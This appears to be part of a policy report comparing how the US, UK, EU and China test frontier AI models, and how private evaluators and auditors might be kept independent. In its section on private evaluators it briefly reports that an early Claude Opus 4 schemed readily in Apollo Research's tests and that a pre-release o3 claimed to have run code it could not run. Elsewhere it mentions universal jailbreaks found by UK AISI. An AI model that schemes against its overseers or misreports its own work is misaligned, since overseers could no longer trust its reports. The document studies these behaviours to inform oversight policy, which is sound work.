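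Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and argued in Fortune (2026) that the country could not regulate its most important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". The government has a good reason to hide test questions, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. That reason doesn't justify hiding the definition of a covered model, the criteria for choosing partners or how officials reach decisions.

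The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September the government handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly all of the pages were redacted and that they revealed little beyond the names of two officials who had taken part. The two sides agreed that month on producing documents, but in early November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to release the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

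### Is it licensing?

The order disclaims mandatory licensing, and the administration has consistently described the framework as voluntary. Just Security, a law and policy journal, also pointed out that the order invokes no statute that could support compulsory licensing, and predicted that the courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose it without one.

Critics reply that the administration gets the same result by other means. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that together they do. The administration decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. In Conner's view, OpenAI's agreement two weeks after the action against Anthropic was voluntary only in name. The centre leans left, but the right-leaning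 Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion the day GPT-5.6 launched. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime and said that events had confirmed the foundation's earlier warning.

Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to the process. Conner proposes that Congress pass a law giving the president temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

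The critics are right about the effect, at least for the two companies concerned. Export controls provided the compulsion that the order lacks, and after 12 June any developer would think hard before refusing a request. But one forced withdrawal and one request that a company accepted are little evidence from which to describe a system. The arrangement also lacks most of what a company would expect from a licence, such as a published standard, a deadline, a written decision and a right of appeal, and in that respect it is worse for developers than the licensing that the order disclaims.

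### Britain's institute and its dependence on goodwill

In September 2026 the US administration reportedly asked that American agencies test new models before the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did. Britain had no legal power to insist on testing first. The institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models with their developers' agreement, and no British law obliges a company to hand over a model or wait for the results.

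The British institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Its staff examine whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or attack computer systems, whether it can operate without human control, and how easily users can defeat its safeguards. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both. According to Anthropic's statement about Fable, the institute was still testing safeguards alongside the US government in June 2026, before a major launch.

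The institute also publishes general findings, and in December 2025 it reported that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. It had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though finding them was taking more effort for some systems. Such findings show the public how fast the field is moving, but they are less useful for deciding whether to trust a particular product, because the institute chooses what to publish and has to keep the trust of the companies that supply the models.

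Early access is the easiest part of the arrangement to lose. A developer can give the institute a few days instead of several weeks, or offer a version with its safeguards on when the testers need one without them. The institute can complain, but the company could respond by ending its cooperation. The American framework now adds to the uncertainty because it does not make clear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. If American agencies used their full 30 days first and the developer then released the model at once, UK AISI would have no time to test it before release.

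### The European Union's powers

The European Union has enforcement powers that Britain lacks. The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on developers took effect. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the Act, the AI Office can first require a developer to supply documents and information. If these are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying, the Office may evaluate the model itself. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its advisory panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to do this and demand access to the model through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, including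 the source code.

After an evaluation, the Commission can require the developer to comply with the Act or, if the evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses access or ignores a demand faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company behind Model M has a turnover of $300 million, 3% of which is $9 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million. It could challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

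Suppose M went on sale in Europe in January 2027 and the scientific panel warned that it was good at finding flaws in hospital software. The AI Office could ask for the company's own cyber tests, run new ones and, if the results were bad, have M taken off the European market. The company would know which legal test applied and could answer the case against it, whereas Anthropic could do neither on 12 June.

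However, none of this has to happen before release. The developer's own duties apply by then, but the AI Office evaluates a model only when something seems wrong. A late recall still works for a model that runs on the company's servers, but not for weights that people have already downloaded. The Act does not oblige the Commission to publish an evaluation, and officials must protect trade secrets and source code. The Commission's powers are clear, but as of December 2026, after four months of enforcement, it is uncertain how willing the Commission is to use them.

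### China's assessment before public release

China has the clearest release condition of the four. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. The measures exempt research and a company's internal use, so they place no condition on development or internal deployment.

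The developer tests the model first, either itself or through an outside firm. It then submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials review the documents and test the model with their own questions before the central administration decides on the filing.

A technical standard, first issued in 2024 and since turned into a national standard, lists 31 risks to test for in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical advice. The developer must also check samples of the training data. To test the model's answers, the developer must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions and draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. On two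 further sets of questions, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

If Model M's company wanted to offer it in Shanghai, M could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. It would also have to refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of 300 legitimate ones. The limit on refusing legitimate questions stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything.

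These pass marks suit the system's main purpose, which is to control what a chatbot tells millions of people, but they are too lenient for dangerous capabilities. Even one complete and correct set of instructions for a nerve agent in 1,000 answers would be unacceptable. The standard also measures what the model says in ordinary use, whereas testing for dangerous capabilities requires experts to try to draw them out.

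The regulator lists the services it has approved, 302 by the end of 2024, but does not publish their test results. Chinese developers can still read the pass marks in advance, whereas the American definition of a covered model is unavailable to developers outside the White House meetings. China has shown that a government can run compulsory tests on hundreds of services before release, but its experience offers little evidence of whether such tests would catch the dangers that worry the other three governments.

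| Government | Legal basis | Who tests | What they test | When | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary agreements and Executive Order 14409; export controls used once to force a withdrawal | CAISI, the NSA and other agencies | Mainly cyber skills under the order | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Benchmark and framework secret; CAISI's reports reportedly paused in June 2026 |
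| Britain | None; developers consent | UK AISI | Weapons knowledge, cyber skills, autonomy, safeguards | Before or after release, as agreed | Selected findings |
| European Union | AI Act | AI Office, or experts it appoints | Compliance and systemic risk | When documents fall short or a risk appears | No duty to publish evaluations |
| China | Interim Measures of 2023 | The developer or its contractor, then the internet regulator | Mostly content, including politics | Before a public service opens | Pass marks and lists of approved services |

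### What public testers bring, and what they bring with them

Government officials with access to intelligence on weapons programmes or foreign hackers can test a model against unpublished methods that a private tester may not know. A private evaluator that finds a problem can warn the developer or, if its contract allows, the public, but some governments can also restrict the model. The European Commission can order a recall, and the US Commerce Department cut off access to two models for hundreds of millions of people in one evening.

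Finding and keeping staff is harder. People who can test a frontier model can usually earn far more working for its developer. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration has gutted federal agencies and is susceptible to outside interests, and that both undermine trust in its ability to oversee AI. Mitchell reported that in April 2026 the administration changed its mind about appointing a former Anthropic researcher as director of CAISI. Hiring from AI companies brings in expertise but also raises suspicions of bias, and a government that avoids everyone with such a background will have few candidates left.

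The American scheme has so few public rules that an administration could abuse it for political ends. Conner imagines an administration that names one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other, or that delays one company's model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. No evidence shows that either has happened, but secret criteria would make such abuses hard to detect. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a government that decides when a company can start earning money from a model can demand concessions in return, and that these may later extend to the content the model is allowed to produce. The institute cites China, where the state decides which AI products citizens can use and what content those products may produce.

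The NSA, which tests Anthropic's models, is also part of the Defense Department, which had been fighting the company in court since February over whether to label it a "supply chain risk". The department wants frontier models for its own work, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June told the national security agencies to make the most advanced ones widely available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model's hacking skills is well placed to measure them, but it may not be the best judge of whether the public should have access to them or how much to tell the public about them.

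Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a partial remedy for the NSA's double role in setting and applying the threshold. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors, placing another technical body between the developers and the NSA. These centres are non-profit or university-run laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Liu's candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience of AI and cybersecurity work for the agencies concerned.

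Under the plan, the centres would carry out the assessments and security-cleared federal officials would still make the decisions, much as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, so that outsiders could check who deserved early access. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money but thinks the existing contracts would keep both manageable.

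The centres could catch technical errors in a classified test without making it public, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they would not depend on the developers' money. They would still depend on government money, though. The Defense Department sponsors several of them and would choose the assessors, so a centre that contradicted the NSA would be contradicting part of its main customer. The proposal would therefore protect the tests from the companies' influence rather better than from the administration's, and its published criteria for partners may prove more valuable than its use of the centres.

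## Private evaluators and the bodies that would license them

Private organisations already do much of the outside testing of frontier models. They don't depend on a government's budget, but they have no legal power to demand access to a model and rarely see classified material. They also differ greatly in what they can test. If a law requires only "a third party", the evaluation could be weeks of determined attempts to break the model or a review of the company's paperwork.

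### Who does the work

METR, the non-profit that tested GPT-4 in 2023, measures what AI agents can do on their own. It times skilled people on software and research tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and reports the task length at which the model fails half the time. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for deception, such as a model hiding its aims or sabotaging the people who oversee it. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because the model schemed so readily. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version. Transluce, another non-profit, builds software that searches for odd behaviour across thousands of conversations. It found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code it had no way to run.

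These groups know models well, but few of their staff could judge whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work. Biosecurity specialists, such as the non-profit SecureBio, provide some of the missing expertise. Security firms measure a model's hacking skills, try to defeat its safeguards and look for ways to steal its weights. If a firm's attacks fail, the developer learns only that this firm could not succeed in the time it had.

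Accountancy and certification firms examine the company. They can check whether the right people approved a release and whether the company ran the tests it promised. In January 2025 the certifier Schellman certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Such a certificate shows that a company has a process, but not that any particular model is safe. In medicine, the certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse while the company spent years filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

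The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, describes what outside evaluators can add to a developer's own tests. They can rerun those tests, which exposes errors in the original work but requires a nearly identical model and the exact prompts. They can review a test's design and perhaps notice that a hacking exercise measures puzzle-solving more than the ability to carry out real attacks, though a review on paper will miss a bug in the code that ran the test. They can also use their own methods to find dangers the developer never looked for, but the results are hard to compare with anyone else's.

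The company behind Model M would therefore need several evaluators. A security firm could test whether M finds flaws in hospital software, and a biosecurity group could test whether it helps a novice grow a pathogen. An auditor reading the company's minutes might notice if executives had ignored the results, something the other two evaluators would miss.

### Auditing the auditors

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded a non-profit to promote the auditing of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he wrote with colleagues, argues that private auditors should do this work under public oversight. It notes that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer's safety claims are true. Publishing more would help only so far, because some of the relevant details are legitimately secret and most take an expert to interpret. Someone trustworthy therefore has to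 examine the secret material and report a conclusion that others can rely on.

Private evaluators would do this work, but customers and regulators would need a reason to trust them. The first safeguard is accreditation, an oversight body's formal recognition that an evaluator is competent and independent. An applicant might have to show that its staff can elicit a model's abilities, that it can keep the model's weights secure, and that it has no stake in the developer.

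An evaluator that was careful when it applied for a license may become careless later, so the second safeguard is a body that inspects evaluators' work. The template is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, turned out to have approved misleading accounts. Accounting firms must register with the board before they audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The board inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, checking in selected audits whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion.

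The third safeguard is the power to withdraw recognition. The PCAOB can fine a firm, suspend it or cancel its registration, which ends its business with listed companies. Suppose an accredited evaluator reported that M had only weak hacking skills, but its records showed inspectors that it had tried each task once, with a single prompt. The inspectors could order new tests, and if the evaluator repeatedly tested this poorly, they could bar it from evaluating models.

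The accounting board's record is good evidence that inspection finds faults, but it gives little reason to think that registration prevents them. The board reported that in about 46% of the audits it reviewed for its 2023 inspections, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but these firms were registered and worked in a mature profession with detailed written rules.

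The Frontier Model Forum notes that there are no technical standards for testing the capabilities of frontier models, and that assessors design and analyse their tests differently as a result. An inspector could still check whether an evaluator was independent, kept proper records and did what it said it had done. The inspector would find it much harder to rule that a test was inadequate, because a competent evaluator could reply that no standard required anything better. Until standards developed, accreditation would certify that an evaluator's work was honest and orderly, but not that it was correct.

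Withdrawing an evaluator's licence is also practical only if developers can hire another evaluator. Arthur Andersen's collapse left four large firms to audit most of the world's biggest companies, and regulators have since had good reason to avoid putting another out of business. If only two organisations could test a model for deception, an oversight body would hesitate to bar either.

### Which tests governments should write

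The organization best suited to write a test may not be the best one to run it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares four arrangements for writing tests. A government institute can write a test itself, write it jointly with hired experts, or leave it to independent groups supported by grants, which companies could also fund. The developer can also write the test, and has the skill and access to the model to do so, but it has a conflict of interest. Independent groups have a milder conflict of interest if they depend on developers for their income.

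Thurnherr and colleagues choose among these in two steps. They first ask who can write the test, which depends on how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how much access to a model it takes, and what it costs. They then pick the most suitable of the capable candidates by considering who would finish soonest, who is independent enough given the size of the danger, and whether a public body could tell if the test did not work. A government that can easily check a test can accept one written by a developer, despite the conflict of interest.

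Two of their examples concern biological weapons and lead to different recommendations. To find out whether a model could give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon, testers may need classified data and deep access to the model, so government institutes should write that test in-house. Studying whether a model helps people by explaining published biology requires experts but probably no secret information. A model might also help in many ways, and several independent groups are likely to think of more of them than one office would. They therefore recommend public grants to a number of groups for this work, and possibly a law requiring developers to write some tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for tests of cyber misuse that need only prompts and replies.

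This division of labour seems better than giving the whole job to either side. It leaves governments with the tests that only they can write, and would let the system survive a hostile administration or a budget cut. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that a government institute could become a "single point of failure". They cite an earlier study of nine other auditing regimes, which found that public bodies tend to be more involved where risks are high and information is sensitive, but that too much involvement can make a regime less efficient.

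They also want governments to negotiate access to models on behalf of independent evaluators, so that access doesn't depend on an evaluator staying on good terms with the developer. They propose a form of accreditation less strict than a licence, in which a public body would endorse good test-writers without reducing the number of groups in the field. That suits a young field, but the public body would have little power over bad evaluators if they could work without its endorsement. If release depended on an evaluator's report, evaluators would need to be licensed.

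### The laws that require private scrutiny

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American state law to make large frontier developers hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue match California's.

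M and its company fall below both thresholds. If the company trained a successor above the compute threshold and earned $600 million in 2028, it would qualify on 1 January 2029 and would have to start hiring an auditor that April.

The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on safety frameworks, explain any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. A framework is a public document in which the developer explains how it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the danger, how it protects the weights and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The act defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons, crimes committed without human oversight or a model's escape from control. The bill's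 text lets the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on the company's premises.

Because the developer writes the framework, the audit mostly checks whether the company kept its own promises. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming companies' "compliance with their own standards". If M's company promised to test each model on ten easy hacking tasks, an auditor could confirm that it had done so without running the model. But the act requires the framework to explain how the company takes national and international standards into account, so the audits may become more demanding as such standards appear.

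The act leaves out nearly all the public oversight that Brundage and colleagues recommend. An auditor must show competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accounting has a set of rules by that name, but few such standards exist for frontier AI. The act names no body to accredit auditors, inspect their work or disqualify them, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is good enough. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that hires no auditor for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company just large enough to qualify, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

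California's legislature had passed a stronger version, SB 1047, two years earlier. It would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 if they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A state agency would have issued binding audit rules, giving auditors a public standard and the state some control over them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people would use them.

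Neither California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, nor New York's RAISE Act has an audit clause. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois audit duty has "no analog" in either. Both laws rely on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework much like the Illinois one, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer could apparently comply by truthfully stating that none did. Both states also require reports of serious safety incidents, but California allows 15 days for them.

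The European Union comes closer to requiring an outside test of each model. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way for developers of models with systemic risk to comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in addition to their own (quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025, but a company that does not sign must show compliance with the act in some other way.

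One of the code's two exceptions lets a developer skip outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process. The developer shows this partly by comparing benchmark scores. M, a modest model by the standards of 2026, might well qualify. The exception saves a lot of repeated work, but if the evaluators of the earlier model missed a danger, nobody outside the company will look for it in M.

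The other exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. While the code was being drafted, the European think tank interface argued in its *Position Statement* that outside assessment should be the default and that a developer should be exempt only after a four-week search. The final text gives a public call open for 20 working days, or four weeks, as an example of a sufficient effort. The think tank also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators. Without accreditation, the developer has much freedom to decide that no candidate is qualified.

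### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required private audits of some hiring and promotion software since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose job applicants or decide promotions must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor measures whether the tool favours one sex or race. If the tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. American officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

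For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits in October and November 2023, taking up to half an hour on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers in case the search had missed anything. They counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. A later and wider search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports in all by November 2024, and audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

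The law's main defect is that these numbers do not show whether most employers broke it. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule a human. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring. The original proposal would have covered most such tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Nobody outside the companies could check those claims, and the city kept no central register of audits.

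Local Law 144 also set no limit on bias. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and still comply, but the ratio would be evidence for anyone who wanted to sue it under federal discrimination law. Publishing nothing risked a fine of at most $1,500 a day, and only if somebody complained. Of 386 ratios in the published audits, nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. The published audits therefore probably understate how biased the tools on the market are.

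Enforcement did not make up for the flaws in the law's drafting. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible for enforcing the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the problems included the independence of auditors and the quality of their data and methods, and that the department had hardly consulted the city's own technology office.

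The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to look for violations before receiving complaints. The law did not require the department to investigate on its own initiative, and sources disagree about whether the law allowed it to. *Null Compliance* says the department had no such power, whereas the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed but rarely used.

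SB 315 avoids the worst of this. Whether the law applies depends on a company's operations and revenue, which can be counted, and much less on how the company describes itself. Illinois will also publish a list of the large developers that have registered, and each must send the state a redacted copy of its audit report. The act puts the audit duty on the company that built the model, whereas New York City puts it on employers, who mostly lease their tools and whose auditors often cannot see the vendor's system or its training data. But the act shares two weaknesses with the city's law. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and it doesn't require any official to check whether an audit was good. In New York, the Comptroller found 17 problems only by repeating another public body's work.

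### Too few evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Its members have an interest in saying so, since they could use a shortage of evaluators to argue against compulsory testing, but supporters of compulsory testing agree. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) call the lack of infrastructure a valid concern but argue that waiting would make it worse, because poor practices would become norms. They propose starting with the most capable models and the riskiest uses, and having national authorities accredit the evaluators.

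As a rough estimate, if ten companies each released four covered models a year in Europe, and each model needed an outside evaluation for each of the four dangers the EU's code specifies (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), there would be 160 evaluations a year. If each took three specialists one month, the work would occupy 40 people full-time. That is a small number for a profession, but a lot of people to find when they could work for the developers instead, each knows only one or two of the four subjects, and releases cluster in the same few weeks. The Illinois audits would need fewer specialists in testing models, since much of the work is reading documents and interviewing staff.

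A shortage of evaluators would not necessarily stop releases, because developers could still comply on paper. Evaluators could spend less time with each model, or test only for the dangers they understand. Accountancy firms could take on audits and hire one expert for the technical part. The same two or three evaluators would appear in every developer's reports, so an error in one group's methods would affect the whole industry.

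Europe's exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator could help show whether evaluators are scarce, if the AI Office recorded how often developers used it. Several companies failing to find anyone to test for the same danger would suggest a real shortage. But if only one company kept failing while its competitors succeeded, the terms it offered would be the more likely reason.

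## Who pays, who chooses and who may publish: keeping evaluators independent

A company that has to hire an evaluator can look for a lenient one. Casper and colleagues call this opinion-shopping and explain how it lowers standards across a field. Strict evaluators lose work because companies prefer favourable results, and this gives other evaluators reason to test less thoroughly. Even before testing starts, an evaluator that insists on better access to a model may lose the contract to one that doesn't.

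Opinion-shopping can work even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and a competent evaluator has a 20% chance of missing this ability. If the model's developer commissions three separate evaluations and publishes only the most favourable, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The figure would be lower if the evaluators used similar methods, because they would tend to miss the same things. A public register of every evaluation a company commissions would expose the practice, because readers could see that two reports were missing.

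Credit ratings offer some evidence that payment affects judgement. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

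A developer may pay an AI evaluator, choose it for the job, control its access to future models, and decide what it may publish. Removing one of these dependencies often leaves the others in place. An evaluator that takes no money from a company, for example, can still lose access to that company's next model.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that different arrangements produce more honest audits comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India, where Duflo and other economists ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator.

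Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Private firms audited the plants in the study, visiting three times a year to measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the regulator. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. However, the plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

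The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
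- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and the others 40,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits reported a pollutant as within the limit when a back-check found it above. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulates, fine particles that damage the lungs, when 59% were. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

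Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms also did better work under the new one. So the new terms made the same auditors more honest, without the need to find better ones. Higher pay probably doesn't explain the whole change, since the fee rose by 21,000 rupees while doing the work properly cost an estimated 26,000 more.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations below the other group's, a modest reduction relative to how widely plants differed. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

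The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because plants received them all together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. Back-checks would achieve little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to cover the work. There is some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year.

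### From factories to models

Gujarat's old audit system already had several of the safeguards that people propose for AI evaluators, including certification, rotation and the threat of a ban, but auditors still filed false reports for the companies that paid them. A law that only licensed AI evaluators, and left developers to choose and pay them, could fail in the same way.

The experiment's random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all able to take similar measurements. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise. A public body could still draw evaluators at random from a separate list for each danger, but if a list had only two groups, a developer would have a good idea of which one it would get. The body could instead match evaluators to models by expertise, but developers would then have a reason to lobby the officials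 who did the matching.

Back-checks are more promising. Europe's rules might require roughly 160 evaluations a year, and repeating a fifth of them would mean 32 more evaluations and occupy eight more people full-time. Disagreements would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where auditors and checkers used the same instruments. Two honest teams could get different results from M because one was better at elicitation. But if the first team reported that M could not break into a test network and the second team got M to do it, the first team would clearly have missed something. A regulator could base evaluators' pay on such demonstrated misses rather than on general agreement, since rewarding agreement might encourage evaluators to copy one another's methods.

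The fall in emissions also depended on a legal limit and a regulator willing to punish plants that exceeded it. Few AI rules set such a limit, so independent evaluators might report a model's dangers more honestly without making developers more careful.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. They are right about the size of the effects, but AI evaluators face the same incentive, and it may well be stronger because they have fewer possible clients to replace one they offend.

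### Enron and the 737 MAX

Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. If Andersen had refused to approve Enron's accounts, it would have put both fees at risk. Enron's chief accounting officer had also worked for Andersen.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the law that created the accounting oversight board, dealt with several of these ties. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor. Lead audit partners must hand over a client after five years, and a company must wait a year before hiring someone from its audit team as a senior finance executive. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, wanted companies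 to change audit firms regularly. Congress did not require this, and companies still pay their auditors.

At Boeing, the main problem was that the regulator relied on the manufacturer. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software that Boeing had added to the flight controls repeatedly pushed their noses down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. Boeing staff also misled the FAA's pilot training group about when the software could switch on. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each employee who would act for it and strengthened these employees' protection from interference by managers.

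Enron and the 737 MAX suggest different rules for AI. After Enron, it is hard to defend letting a firm evaluate a model while selling security or consulting services to the model's developer. The 737 MAX shows the risk of letting the developer run the tests while a regulator only reviews the paperwork, because the regulator may not learn about the one change that matters.

### Income from several clients

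Audit rules also limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client. In Britain, an audit firm may not continue to audit a listed company that regularly provides more than 10% of its fees, or an unlisted company that regularly provides more than 15%. AI evaluators would find similar limits hard to meet.

If an evaluator has *n* clients that all pay the same, each provides 1/*n* of its income. Keeping each client's share below 15% takes at least seven clients, since six would provide 16.7% each and seven would provide 14.3%. Keeping it below 10% takes at least 11, since ten would provide exactly 10% each. Unequal fees raise the number of clients needed. If one client pays twice as much as each of the others, the evaluator needs at least 13 clients to keep the largest share below 15%.

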